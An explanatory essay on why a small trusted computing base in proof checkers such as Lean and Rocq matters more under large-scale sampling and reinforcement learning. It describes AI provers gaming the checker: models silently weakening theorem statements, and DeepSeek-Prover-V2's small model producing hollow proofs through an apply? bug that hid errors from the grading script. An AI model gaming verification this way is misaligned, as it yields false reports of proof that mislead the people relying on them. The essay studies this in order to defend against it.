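# Why optimization pressure raises the value of a small trusted computing base

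## What does a proof checker do, and which parts of it have to be trusted?

A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. Well-known examples are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Mathematicians use them to check whether long proofs are correct. Lawrence Paulson, who began Isabelle in 1986, writes in *50 years of proof assistants* that people questioned the 1977 proof of the four-colour theorem because it relied on a lot of ad hoc computer code, until Georges Gonthier formalised the theorem in Coq in 2005. Engineers use the same programs to prove that compilers, processors and operating systems meet their specifications.

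A proof checker is software too, and part of it must be correct for its results to be trustworthy. Designers have long tried to keep that part small, and language models add a new reason to do so. A developer can have a model make thousands of attempts at a theorem, or train it by rewarding whatever the checker accepts. Both processes select for acceptance, so models may become likely to exploit bugs that human users almost never encounter. The counterargument is that most of these bugs require inputs too strange to turn up by accident. Weighing these arguments requires some knowledge of what happens to a proof from when someone writes it to when the system reports success.

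### From proof text to verdict

Take a very small theorem, adapted from a tutorial chapter, Lean's *Tactics*. If A is true and B is true, then "A and B and A" is true. A Lean user could write:

```
theorem sandwich (A B : Prop) (ha : A) (hb : B) : A ∧ B ∧ A := by
  apply And.intro ha
  exact And.intro hb ha
```

The first line, up to the `:=`, is the statement. `A` and `B` stand for any two propositions, and `ha` and `hb` name the assumptions that `A` and `B` hold. The two lines below are the proof text, written in tactics, which are commands that build a proof. `apply And.intro ha` applies the rule for joining two proved propositions with "and", supplies `ha` for the left half, and leaves `B ∧ A` as the remaining goal. The last line proves that goal.

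Everything that turns this text into something checkable, and that reports the result, is the front end. Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of the system's reference manual, sets out the order of work. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, and macros rewrite convenient notation into more basic notation. The elaborator then runs the tactics, fills in whatever the user left implicit, and translates the result into a much simpler core language. For this theorem the outcome is a one-line object, which Lean can print on request:

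```
fun A B ha hb => ⟨ha, ⟨hb, ha⟩⟩
```

This is the proof term, the low-level proof. The angle brackets make a pair, because in Lean a proof of "X and Y" is a proof of X together with a proof of Y. A longer script that spells out each step produces the same term, so you can't tell from the term how anyone found the proof.

The kernel, the part of the proof assistant that checks each finished proof against the rules of the logic, now receives the term and the translated statement. As Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* explains, Lean treats a proposition as a type, in the programming sense, and a proof as a value of that type, so checking a proof amounts to type checking. The kernel works from the inside out. `hb` has type B and `ha` has type A, so the inner pair has type B ∧ A. Putting `ha` in front of that pair gives A ∧ B ∧ A, and the `fun` at the start turns this into "for all A and B, if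 A and if B, then A ∧ B ∧ A". This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. It would have rejected `⟨hb, ⟨hb, ha⟩⟩`, whose type starts with B. The comparison is harder for real theorems, because two expressions can look different but agree once computed, such as 2 + 2 and 4, and the kernel has to do that computation itself.

Finally, the editor reports the result to the user by showing two blue check marks beside the theorem. They mean that the statement made it through the front end and that the kernel accepted a proof of it, given the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The front end turns each `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, into an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean's developers warn in their guidance on validating proofs that the check marks appear even when a lemma the theorem depends on contains a `sorry`. The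 command `#print axioms` exposes this by listing every axiom behind a theorem. For ordinary mathematics, the list should contain at most three standard axioms.

### What belongs to the trusted base

The phrase "trusted computing base" comes from computer security. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as all the protection mechanisms in a system, including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, by Appel and colleagues, applies the idea to proofs, where the base is all the code that the user must trust as correct. For a proof assistant, then, the trusted base is all the software and hardware that must be correct for an accepted proof to be a real proof.

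Tactics mostly stay outside the trusted computing base. A tactic may run a huge search and be full of bugs, but it outputs a term, which the kernel checks, so the worst a buggy tactic can do is make a proof fail. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide by the developer ammkrn for people who want to write their own checker, concludes that tactics "do not need to be trusted at all". The same is true of an AI prover. It produces text, the front end builds a term from the text, and the kernel checks the term regardless of who or what wrote it.

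The front end is harder to classify because it translates both the statement and the proof. The kernel rejects a garbled proof, but if the front end garbles the statement, the kernel may correctly check a proof of a different theorem, and the user still sees a success. This is a practical concern in Lean, where any file can define new notation that changes how Lean interprets the lines after it.

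Untrusted code can sometimes get around the kernel. A metaprogram is code inside a proof file that builds proofs or declarations, and tactics are the most common kind. Lean's metaprograms can perform arbitrary actions on the computer that runs them, including adding a theorem to Lean's records without sending it through the kernel. Lean's developers therefore supply lean4checker, a separate tool that reads the stored results and replays them through the kernel. Rocq has a similar problem. In *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct*, a thread on the Rocq forum, one participant insists that tactics have never belonged to the trusted base, but concedes that the kernel shares memory with the untrusted code that fills in missing details. A sufficiently strange term can make that code malfunction and corrupt the kernel's memory. Rocq's separate checker, rocqchk, avoids at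 least part of this problem because it does not load plugins.

| Part | Its job | In the trusted base? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic and axioms | Fix what counts as a proof | Yes |
| Kernel | Checks the term against the statement | Yes |
| Front end, working on the statement | Translates the claim | Yes, unless someone inspects the translation |
| Front end and tactics, working on the proof | Build the term | No, if they cannot tamper with the kernel or its records |
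| AI prover | Writes the proof text | No, on the same condition |
| Operating system and hardware | Run all of the above | Yes |
| Grading script, where there is one | Turns Lean's output into "proved" or "not proved" | Yes |

The trusted base can also grow without the user noticing. Some Lean tactics save time by running compiled code and accepting the result through an axiom, so a proof that uses them depends on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel.

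### Two ways to build a trustworthy checker

Both classic designs date from the early decades of the subject, and one was shaped largely by limited computer memory. Robin Milner's first proof checker, Stanford LCF of 1972, stored proofs in full, and they soon filled the machine's memory. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* describes Milner's remedy for the successor system at Edinburgh, which carried out the steps of a proof but kept only the theorems.

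A checker can safely throw away the steps of a proof only if nothing except a valid step can produce a theorem. Milner ensured this with a programming language, ML, in which "theorem" is a protected data type. Only the functions for the axioms and the rules of inference can create a value of that type. For the small theorem above, one function call yields "assuming A, A" and another "assuming B, B". The rule for "and" combines them into "assuming A and B, B ∧ A", and a second use of it gives "assuming A and B, A ∧ B ∧ A". Users can write programs of any complexity that call these functions in any order, but ML rejects any program that would create a theorem another way. This is the LCF approach, which Isabelle and the HOL family follow. The kernel of such a system is the set of functions that can create theorems.

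The other design keeps the low-level proof so that someone else can check it. Nicolaas de Bruijn built the first such system, Automath, in 1967. A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, named after him, if a small independent program can recheck its proofs. According to Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, its main attraction is that a reader who absolutely distrusts the supplied proof can write their own checker, and then has to trust only that checker and the logic. Under the LCF approach, the same reader has to trust the kernel, since the system provides no certificate.

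Rocq and Lean meet the criterion because they store proof terms, and people have written independent checkers for Lean. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a second complete checker, written in Lean itself, which could verify all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Another, nanoda, is written in Rust. Such checkers work from an exported file of terms, and according to ammkrn, export is the only way for a user to stop relying on the parts of Lean outside the kernel.

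Errors are still possible in both designs. Naskrecki notes in *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* that one wrong inference function breaks an LCF kernel, and a wrong certificate checker breaks a kernel that relies on checking certificates. Both designs concentrate the risk in a limited amount of code, though kernels differ a good deal in size.

### Why one proof of False is enough

Logic has a proposition, written False in Lean, that should have no proof and from which any statement follows. Lean's tutorial demonstrates this in two lines by declaring an axiom that asserts False and then deriving 1 = 0. If a flaw in the kernel, however obscure, lets it accept a single proof of False, it will therefore accept a proof of every statement, including the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. Accepting a falsehood such as 1 = 0 is just as serious, because the system can also prove that 1 is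 not 0, and the two together give False.

A soundness bug is a fault in the kernel that lets in a proof of a false statement. The HOL system had one in the 1980s, in its rule for introducing new constants. Gordon recalls that the rule "seemed 'obviously correct'" until Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently found the bug. A user could define a constant c as shorthand for a formula whose truth varied with a hidden type, such as "any two things of this type are equal", which is true of a type with one member and false of a type with two. Choosing each type in turn gave c = true and c = false, and so true = false. An extra condition on the rule fixed it.

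A pipeline bug is a bug outside the kernel, in the front end or the grading script, that makes an unproved theorem count as proved. For example, a script that checks only for errors would pass a theorem whose key lemma is a `sorry`, even though the kernel worked correctly. Such a bug can do as much damage as a kernel bug. Rute (2025) argued on the Lean community's chat server that if a tool for comparing proofs with reference statements ever wrongly reports a theorem as solved, people should treat the failure like a kernel bug.

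A misformalized statement is a formal statement whose meaning differs from what its author intended. For example, someone might formalize Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, with a faulty definition of "prime" that includes every number. The proof is then trivial (n is 1 plus n − 1), and the kernel correctly accepts it, but it doesn't establish Goldbach's conjecture. This is the author's mistake. If the author's text was correct but code in the proof file changed how Lean interprets it, the error is a pipeline bug.

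Any of these can lead to a false verification, in which the system reports success although nobody has proved the intended claim.

### The verdict as a reward

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it will give a different proof each time a user asks. With sampling, the developer requests many attempts at the same theorem, runs the checker on each, and keeps any that pass. Failed attempts use computing time but no human attention. Coding agents add a feedback step in which the checker returns an error and the model revises its proof. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, zoep (2026), a developer of the CertiRocq compiler, describes such a loop producing about 7,800 lines of proof in roughly four days, sometimes unattended for hours. A comparable proof by hand had taken several months. The model sometimes got stuck and needed guidance, and zoep warns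 that language models can silently weaken a theorem statement to make it easier to prove.

Reinforcement learning uses the checker's verdicts to change the model. In the simplest arrangement, the model attempts many theorems, and each attempt scores 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that outputs like the ones that scored 1 become more probable, and the cycle repeats.

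Developers like this arrangement because human experts read proofs slowly and a confident wrong argument can fool them. A checker runs without supervision, and persuasive prose does not affect it. Developers also need only formal statements of the training theorems, not human-written proofs. But an attempt scores 1 whenever the front end, kernel and grading script together report success, so one that succeeds through a bug in any of them gets the same score as a real proof.

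Optimization pressure changes the kind of author a proof checker has to withstand. In 2022 Paulson considered a contractor who hides gaps in a verification by tampering with how the system parses or displays formulas, and thought that engineering a proof assistant against such threats "smacks of paranoia". Lean's developers now distinguish honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader, and they put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. For high-risk cases, such as proof competitions with large rewards and unaligned AI, they recommend a tool called comparator. The user writes the statement in a separate trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports the proof term, replays it through Lean's kernel, an outside checker or both, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted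 file. They say the user still has to trust that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator and its sandbox work correctly, that no single bug affects all the checkers, and that a human wrote the right statement.

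## Why would a large search find bugs that human users almost never meet?

The worry about optimization pressure rests on an argument with five steps:

1. Proof checkers contain bugs, and some of those bugs let false proofs through.
2. People who honestly want to prove something seldom write the inputs that trigger such bugs.
3. A search keeps whatever the checker accepts, for whatever reason the checker accepted it.
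4. False proofs are therefore more common among the outputs a search keeps than among the outputs it tries. For a hard enough theorem, they can outnumber the real ones.
5. A smaller trusted base contains fewer bugs for a search to find.

If all of this holds, a small trusted base is worth more to a developer who samples a billion proofs than to a mathematician who checks one. The argument doesn't assume that the model wants to cheat or knows how the checker works.

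Hardly anyone disputes that checkers have bugs. Lean's release notes record fixes for soundness bugs in the official kernel, and the HOL rule for new constants had one in the 1980s. But honest users rarely trigger such bugs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made a similar point in their 1975 design principles for secure computer systems, which Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduced for a university course. They wrote that errors which open an improper route into a system "will not be noticed during normal use", because normal use seldom includes attempts to take such a route. In the same way, a mathematician with a correct proof never finds out whether the kernel would also have accepted a subtly wrong one. Mathematicians often submit wrong proofs, but their mistakes are mostly ordinary ones, such as a forgotten case, which kernels reject every day.

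Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that since use will not reveal these errors, people have to find them by reading the code line by line, which works only if the design is small and simple. They called this principle "economy of mechanism", and their reason for it held long before anyone could sample millions of proofs.

### How selection amplifies rare events

Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) contains a toy case that shows why selection should favour rare failures. Garrabrant draws random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. He puts the chance that any one of them exceeds 4 at about 0.006%, though the exact figure is nearer 0.003%. A million draws will include about 30 numbers above 4, so if he keeps only the largest, it almost certainly exceeds 4. Keeping the largest is enough to produce an extreme value, even though every number is drawn at random.

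Another of his examples concerns small errors in the target. Suppose you draw ten numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499. It will probably be near 0 or near 1, with roughly even odds, and changing 0.499 to 0.501 makes almost no difference. With an enormous number of draws, however, the 0.499 rule nearly always picks a number close to 1, and the 0.501 rule picks one close to 0. Similarly, a sound kernel and one with an obscure bug agree on practically everything people submit. But in an enormous search for a proof of a false statement, the buggy kernel may end up accepting a "proof", while the sound one accepts nothing.

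Garrabrant adds that he is not talking only about adversaries, and that "any optimization at all messes with small probabilities and errors drastically". An optimizer can find a bug in a proof checker in two ways. In accidental discovery, it produces an input that triggers a bug without having looked for one. In directed search, a person or model uses knowledge of how the checker works to look for a bug. The five-step argument is mainly about accidental discovery. Directed search needs much less luck, so it makes the problem worse.

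*Optimization Amplifies* opens with the question of whether any number above 2 consists only of 0s and 1s in every base from 2 to 6. (The number 82,000 does in bases 2 to 5.) Nobody has proved that no such number exists, although a rough probability estimate makes one extremely unlikely. In a comment on the essay, one reader makes the good objection that the number either exists or doesn't, and a superintelligence would not change that. Likewise, if a kernel has no soundness bug, no amount of sampling will create one. A search raises the chance that somebody triggers an existing bug, but not the chance that one exists. Shrinking the trusted base reduces the chance that a bug exists, which explains both the value of a small base and its limit.

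### Acceptance as a measure of proof

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. For example, exam results may track how much pupils learn until a school's funding depends on them. In proof search, the measure is the checker's acceptance and the goal is a real proof. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four ways such measures fail, and MIRI's *New paper* (2018) announced a longer treatment that he wrote with David Manheim.

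The mildest is the regressional effect, in which choosing the option with the best score also selects for the difference between the score and the goal. Height correlates with basketball skill, but a random seven-footer in his twenties probably plays worse than the best player, who is eight or nine inches shorter. Accepted proofs are a very simple case, because the checker accepts an attempt that is either correct or hits a bug in the checker, and keeping the accepted attempts selects for both.

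In the extremal effect, a relationship observed in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of height and basketball ability. Taller people tend to be better players, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. A proof checker's good record comes mostly from proofs that people wrote, of statements they had reason to believe. A proof it accepts after a billion attempts at an open problem may look nothing like those, so the record is weak evidence that the proof is valid.

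The adversarial effect needs an agent with a goal, which learns what the measure is and games it, as an aspiring basketball player might by lying about his height. For a proof checker, this is a directed search for bugs. Garrabrant thinks the effect is very difficult to prevent, and his few suggestions come with heavy caveats. The causal effect arises when someone manipulates the measure instead of choosing among options, and he notes that it disappears under plain sampling. The regressional and extremal effects remain, and a model can produce both without any information about a bug.

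*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues that puts this worry in general terms. A proxy reward, which stands in for a true goal, is hackable if some change in behaviour raises it while lowering the true reward. When the set of possible behaviours is large enough (technically, when it contains an open set), every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning it gives every behaviour the same score.

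Ranking provers by how many theorems a buggy checker accepts can give a different order from ranking them by how many they have really proved. Suppose one prover gets 50 theorems out of 100 accepted, all with real proofs. Another gets 60 accepted, 15 of them through an exploit. Training on acceptance favours the second prover, although it has proved only 45. The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but it gives no probability that training will move from the first to the second. A companion result shows that, under a mild condition, an imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists when the set of behaviours is finite.

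### The arithmetic of many attempts

All the figures in this calculation are illustrative. Let q be the chance that a single attempt is a false proof that the checker accepts, and suppose that attempts are independent. One attempt avoids this outcome with chance 1 − q, and N attempts all avoid it with chance (1 − q)^N, so:

P(at least one false accepted proof) = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If q, the chance that a single attempt triggers a kernel bug, is one in a billion, a mathematician who submits a thousand proofs has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering one. A search has about a 0.1% chance after a million attempts, 63% after a billion, and over 99.99% after ten billion. It is disputed whether q is anywhere near one in a billion for a real kernel, because some bugs may need inputs that a model would never write by chance. If q is zero, more attempts make no difference.

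A clean record with human users does not establish how large q is. If each attempt had a one-in-ten-million chance of producing a false accepted proof, a checker would still have a 37% chance of getting through ten million human submissions without accepting a false one. At the same rate, ten billion attempts would produce about a thousand false accepted proofs. This estimate is generous to the checker, since it assumes that a model's attempts resemble what people submit.

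The other quantity that matters is p, the chance that a single attempt is a genuine proof. N attempts yield pN genuine proofs and qN false ones on average, so the false share of accepted proofs is q/(p + q). N cancels out. For any one theorem, more attempts make it likelier that the checker accepts something, but they don't change the expected mix of true and false. The difficulty of the theorem does, as these figures for q = 1 in a billion show:

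| Chance p that one attempt is a genuine proof | False share of accepted proofs | Average attempts until the first acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.00001% | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 50% | 500 million |
| 1 in ten billion | 91% | 900 million |
| 0 (the statement has no proof) | 100% | 1 billion |

There is reason to think that q falls less than p as theorems get harder. A proof of False yields a proof of anything, so an exploit that works on an easy exercise also works on any open problem. The right-hand column shows who needs to worry about exploits. Someone who gives up after a thousand attempts will almost never see a false proof at this q, even of a statement that has no real proof.

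The number of attempts matters again when a developer runs a batch of theorems and counts each one once. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 theorems are fairly easy, with p at 1%, and the other 100 are false as stated. Suppose also that q is now a thousand times larger, at one in a million. With 100 attempts per theorem, the developer gets about 570 real proofs and almost certainly no false ones. With a million attempts per theorem, all 900 easy theorems have real proofs, but about 63 of the false statements also have accepted "proofs", so nearly 7% of the reported successes are wrong. Once the easy theorems are solved, more attempts can raise the total only by proving very hard theorems or ones that can be "proved" only through a bug.

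Some training schemes deliberately direct attempts towards those theorems. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which describes a prover from the Chinese company Meituan, uses a training loop that drops a theorem once the model has solved it on every try in two or more consecutive rounds, and keeps the theorems that the model has never solved for later rounds. This is a sensible use of computing time, but it also means that a false statement stays in the pool indefinitely unless a person removes it or a bug lets a proof through. When the developers measure the prover's performance, they run Lean and also check that the theorem is still the original one, to catch tampering and "hacked" proofs.

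Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, counted wrongly accepted proofs at different numbers of attempts. They ran DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a language model that writes Lean proofs, on 659 problems from PutnamBench, a set of formally stated university competition problems. A proof passed the usual test if it compiled and did not contain the word `sorry`. They listed the axioms behind every passing proof and removed the proofs that relied on `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`. With plain sampling, they removed 4 proofs at 32 attempts per problem and 8 at 128.

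The increase fits the argument, but it is smaller than the formula predicts. If q were small and the same for every problem, four times as many attempts should have produced about four times as many false proofs, or 16. Getting 8 suggests that exploits cluster on certain problems, though counts this small can't support much. The audit removed more proofs, 11 and 19, when Vamshi and Yang used a tree search. This method drafts proof plans and spends further attempts on those that score well, and the score depends partly on how many of a plan's attempts compile. Such a method should find more exploits, because a plan that leads to an exploit earns the same credit from the compiler as one that leads to a proof. Vamshi and Yang explicitly decline to attribute the increase to the search procedure, which seems right with one model and totals this low.

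Their false proofs also came from a bug in the pipeline, not the kernel. In one version of Lean, a tactic called `apply?` could leave a proof unfinished without the usual warning, and the model's developers had already reported that the model exploited this. The plain-sampling count at 32 attempts works out to about one false proof per 5,000 attempts. Exploits can become this common when a model readily writes the text that triggers them, but this rate can't be used to estimate how often a model would exploit an obscure kernel bug.

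### What a smaller base is worth

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson does similar arithmetic for attacks on software. He imagines a product the size of Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10,000 times as long finds about 10,000, which leaves only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but his own inputs yield the lower figures, which make his case stronger.) The defender has to find every bug because the attacker needs only one. Proof checkers have the same problem, because a single proof of False is enough to prove any statement.

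One remedy Anderson considers is making the critical part so small that the defender can find its bugs. His calculation favors the attacker only if there are enough bugs for different testers to find different ones. If a kernel has only one bug left, attacker and defender are looking for the same bug, and the defender's extra hours of testing help. Anderson doubted that software vendors would ship a minimal trusted base any time soon, because it would make work harder for the application developers they wanted to attract. The approach suits proof assistants better, because their designers wanted small kernels from early on.

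How much shrinking helps depends on the strength of the search. Suppose that the number of bugs in a trusted base follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model when many lines of code each have a small, independent chance of containing a bug. If the expected number of bugs is λ, the chance that there are none is e^(−λ). If a search hits each existing bug with chance h, the number of bugs it hits is also Poisson, with mean λh, so:

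P(the search hits at least one bug) = 1 − e^(−λh)

The table compares a large base with 10 expected bugs and a small one with 0.5, then a second pair with 200 and 50. It assumes that one attempt in a billion triggers any given bug. For a rough sense of scale, Anderson guessed that 35 million lines of Windows code might contain a million bugs, perhaps 1% of them critical to security. At that rate of one critical bug per 3,500 lines, 10 bugs correspond to 35,000 lines and 0.5 to 1,750. These are not estimates for any real checker, because kernels get far more scrutiny per line than a commercial operating system.

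| Attempts | Chance of hitting a given bug | Risk with 10 bugs expected | Risk with 0.5 | Points saved | Risk with 200 | Risk with 50 | Points saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.05% | 1 | 18% | 5% | 13 |
| 10 million | 1% | 10% | 0.5% | 9 | 86% | 39% | 47 |
| 360 million | 30% | 95% | 14% | 81 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 10 billion | Nearly 100% | 100% | 39% | 61 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

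Under weak search, cutting the expected number of bugs from 10 to 0.5 lowers risk by about one percentage point, which few users would pay much for. Under strong search, it lowers risk by about 61 points. The reduction is largest at an intermediate strength, where the search has almost certainly found a bug in the large base and probably none in the small one. It shrinks as the search gets stronger, because the search becomes more likely to find any bug in the small base. But the risk for the small base cannot exceed 39%, the chance that it contains any bug at all. Garrabrant's critic made this point about the number puzzle.

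The small base prevents far more false verifications under strong search, where it cuts the risk from near certainty to 39%, than under weak search, where it cuts a 1% risk by a factor of 20. The relative reduction is smaller under strong search, a factor of about 2.5, but the harm depends on how many false verifications occur.

Under weak search, cutting the expected number of bugs from 200 to 50 lowers the risk by 13 percentage points, compared with one point for going from 10 to 0.5. Under strong search, going from 200 to 50 lowers the risk by practically nothing, because the optimizer needs only one bug and is about as likely to find one among 50 as among 200. So optimization pressure raises the value of a small trusted base only if the base is small enough to have a fair chance of containing no bug that the search can reach. An even chance requires fewer than about 0.7 expected reachable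 bugs, and a 90% chance requires about 0.1. Against a strong search, halving the expected number from 10 to 5 lowers the risk by less than one point, while halving it from 1 to 0.5 lowers it by 24.

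## What does reinforcement learning do once a false proof has been accepted?

Sampling does not change the model, so if a checker accepts one hollow proof in a billion attempts, it will accept about one more in the next billion. Under reinforcement learning, rewarding a hollow proof can raise q, the chance of a false accepted proof, which the earlier calculations held fixed. How fast q rises depends heavily on the training method.

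### How fast a rare trick grows

Suppose that on each attempt a model has probability x of using a trick that can fool the checker. The checker accepts a share a of the attempts that use the trick and a share s of the others. The difference, D = a − s, is the trick's reward advantage, and the average reward per attempt is s + xD.

Training adjusts numbers inside the model, not x itself. In the simplest version a single number θ controls the trick, and θ is the log-odds of using it:

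θ = ln(x / (1 − x))

A probability x of one half corresponds to θ = 0, and a probability of one in a million corresponds to θ ≈ −13.8. A small change in θ changes x by about x(1 − x) times that amount.

The plain policy gradient, the textbook method, moves θ in proportion to its effect on the average reward. Since x adds D to the reward for each unit, and θ moves x at the rate x(1 − x), this gives:

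dθ/dt = x(1 − x)D

Here t is training time, measured so that an update with a learning rate of 0.01 advances it by 0.01. The factor x is there because the model learns that the trick pays only from attempts that use it. At x = 1 in a million and D = 0.5, the log-odds rise by 0.0000005 per unit of time. Solving the equation gives the time the trick needs to go from a starting chance x₀ to one half:

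T = (1/D) × [1/x₀ − 1/(1 − x₀) + 2 ln((1 − x₀)/x₀)]

For small x₀ the first term dominates, so T is about 1/(x₀D), or two million units in this example.

The natural gradient corrects for the fact that the same change in θ can alter the model's behaviour a lot or hardly at all. It divides the plain gradient by the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to θ. For a choice between two options this is x(1 − x), so the slow factor cancels:

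dθ/dt = D

T = (1/D) × ln((1 − x₀)/x₀)

Starting from one in a million, the trick now reaches one half after 13.8/0.5, or about 28 units.

| Starting chance of the trick | Plain gradient, time to reach one half | Natural gradient, time to reach one half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 2,000 | 14 |
| 1 in a million | about 2 million | 28 |
| 1 in a billion | about 2 billion | 41 |

Under the plain gradient, a trick that starts out a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times longer to spread, and the training run will probably end first. Under the natural gradient, being a thousand times rarer adds only about 14 units of training time. The growth is also hard to notice early. A trick that starts at one in a million stays below 1% for about 18 units, during which someone reading a few dozen proofs would probably miss it, and then rises from 1% to 99% in another 18.

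Practical methods fall somewhere between these two. Many limit how far an update may shift the model's output probabilities, which is the idea behind the natural gradient, and common optimizers enlarge small gradients. But both formulas also average over infinitely many attempts, while a real training step uses a limited batch. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Lean prover from the company DeepSeek that trained on 256 problems at a time with 32 attempts at each, or 8,192 attempts per step. At that rate, a one-in-a-million trick would turn up about once every 122 steps, and the model would learn nothing about it from the steps in between.

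When the model does find the trick, training can reinforce it strongly. DeepSeek used GRPO, a method that compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half of the 32 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of 1, whereas a single success gets a weight of about 5.6. A false proof of a theorem that the model cannot otherwise prove therefore has more than five times the influence of a real proof of a theorem that it proves half the time.

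Expert iteration, a simpler scheme that DeepSeek also used, trains the next version of the model to imitate the proofs that Lean accepts. If the new model copied the mix of accepted attempts exactly, each round would multiply the odds of the trick by a/s. With a at 52% and s at 2% (again D = 0.5), the odds grow 26-fold per round, and the trick's share of attempts passes one half in the fifth round. DeepSeek mixed the accepted proofs with other training data, which would slow this growth. But it also aimed new attempts at problems that earlier rounds had failed to solve, where s is close to zero and a/s can be huge.

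### How a trick spreads from one problem to another

A model uses the same parameters for every theorem, so when training rewards a proof, it raises the probability of the commands in that proof wherever the context looks similar. A trick that the model learned on one problem therefore becomes more likely on problems where it has never been rewarded. The update also makes every line of the accepted proof more likely, including lines that played no part in fooling the checker.

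Whether the trick becomes common depends on the mix of problems. Suppose the checker accepts the trick half the time. On easy problems, where ordinary attempts pass 90% of the time, D is −0.4, and training discourages the trick. On hard problems, where ordinary attempts pass 1% of the time, D is +0.49, and training encourages it. If the model can't tell easy problems from hard ones, the trick becomes more common once hard problems make up more than about 45% of the pool. If the model can tell them apart, it learns to attempt real proofs of easy theorems and to cheat on hard ones. Training loops that retire solved theorems, as LongCat's does, raise the share of hard problems in the pool, which favours the trick.

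### The hollow proofs of DeepSeek-Prover-V2

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025 in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model proved 88.9% of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a set of formalized competition problems, and 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench. Its reinforcement learning used a pass-or-fail reward.

Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", Ren and colleagues also reported the surprising result that the small model, in the mode that writes proofs without reasoning first, solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large one did not. The small model often used two library items about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and neither item appeared in the large model's output. The paper's appendix includes two of these proofs, for problems 2005 A4 and 2007 B4.

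The small model did oddly well on PutnamBench in this mode. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 23 problems, compared with 16 for the large model in the same mode and only 11 for the small model when it reasoned first. The large model did better in this mode on the paper's other main benchmarks, as one would expect.

Lean users worked out the explanation within about two days, mostly in a thread on the community's chat server that Jiang had opened to announce the result in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025). On 1 May Wang Jingting, who had been running the small model, pointed out that both appendix proofs relied on `apply?`, the tactic behind the false proofs that Vamshi and Yang counted, and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. Jason Rute, a machine-learning researcher, agreed that something looked wrong, since the proof ignored most of the theorem's assumptions. Marco Dos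 Santos ran one of the proofs through a different checking server, which accepted it only if `sorry` was allowed. Pietro Monticone tested both in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and found them incomplete.

The miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek had released looked clean at first, and Auguste Poiroux found no problems when he ran them all through Lean 4.9.0. Monticone then noticed an `apply?` in one validation proof, which turned out to be hollow too. The theorem was that n non-negative numbers with a product of 1 have a sum of at least n. The proof's sensible plan was to show that the average of some non-negative numbers is at least their geometric mean, then derive the theorem from that. The gap was in the first step. As Thomas Zhu later observed in another thread, the model had written the exponent 1/m with whole-number division, which rounds it down to 0 for every m above 1. The step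 therefore claimed that any two or more non-negative numbers average at least 1, which is false, so no real proof could have filled the gap.

`apply?` searches the library for a theorem that finishes the current goal and prints suggestions for a human user. If nothing finishes the goal, it leaves the same kind of placeholder as `sorry` so that the user can carry on with the rest of the proof. Lean should then warn that the theorem is incomplete. Zhu concluded that in versions up to 4.12.0, a failed `apply?` left the placeholder without recording an error, and that the placeholder suppressed later error messages.

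When Monticone gave Lean 4.9.0 a false statement with a bare `apply?` as its proof, Lean still printed the warning about a missing proof. The hollow proofs also took a detour through cardinal numbers. Lean sorts its types into levels to avoid logical paradoxes, and the detour brought in a level that the theorem's statement did not mention. This caused an error while the front end was finishing the theorem, and the placeholder hid that error as well. The front end never sent the theorem to the kernel or added it to Lean's records. It printed neither an error nor the warning, so a script that read only those messages counted the theorem as proved.

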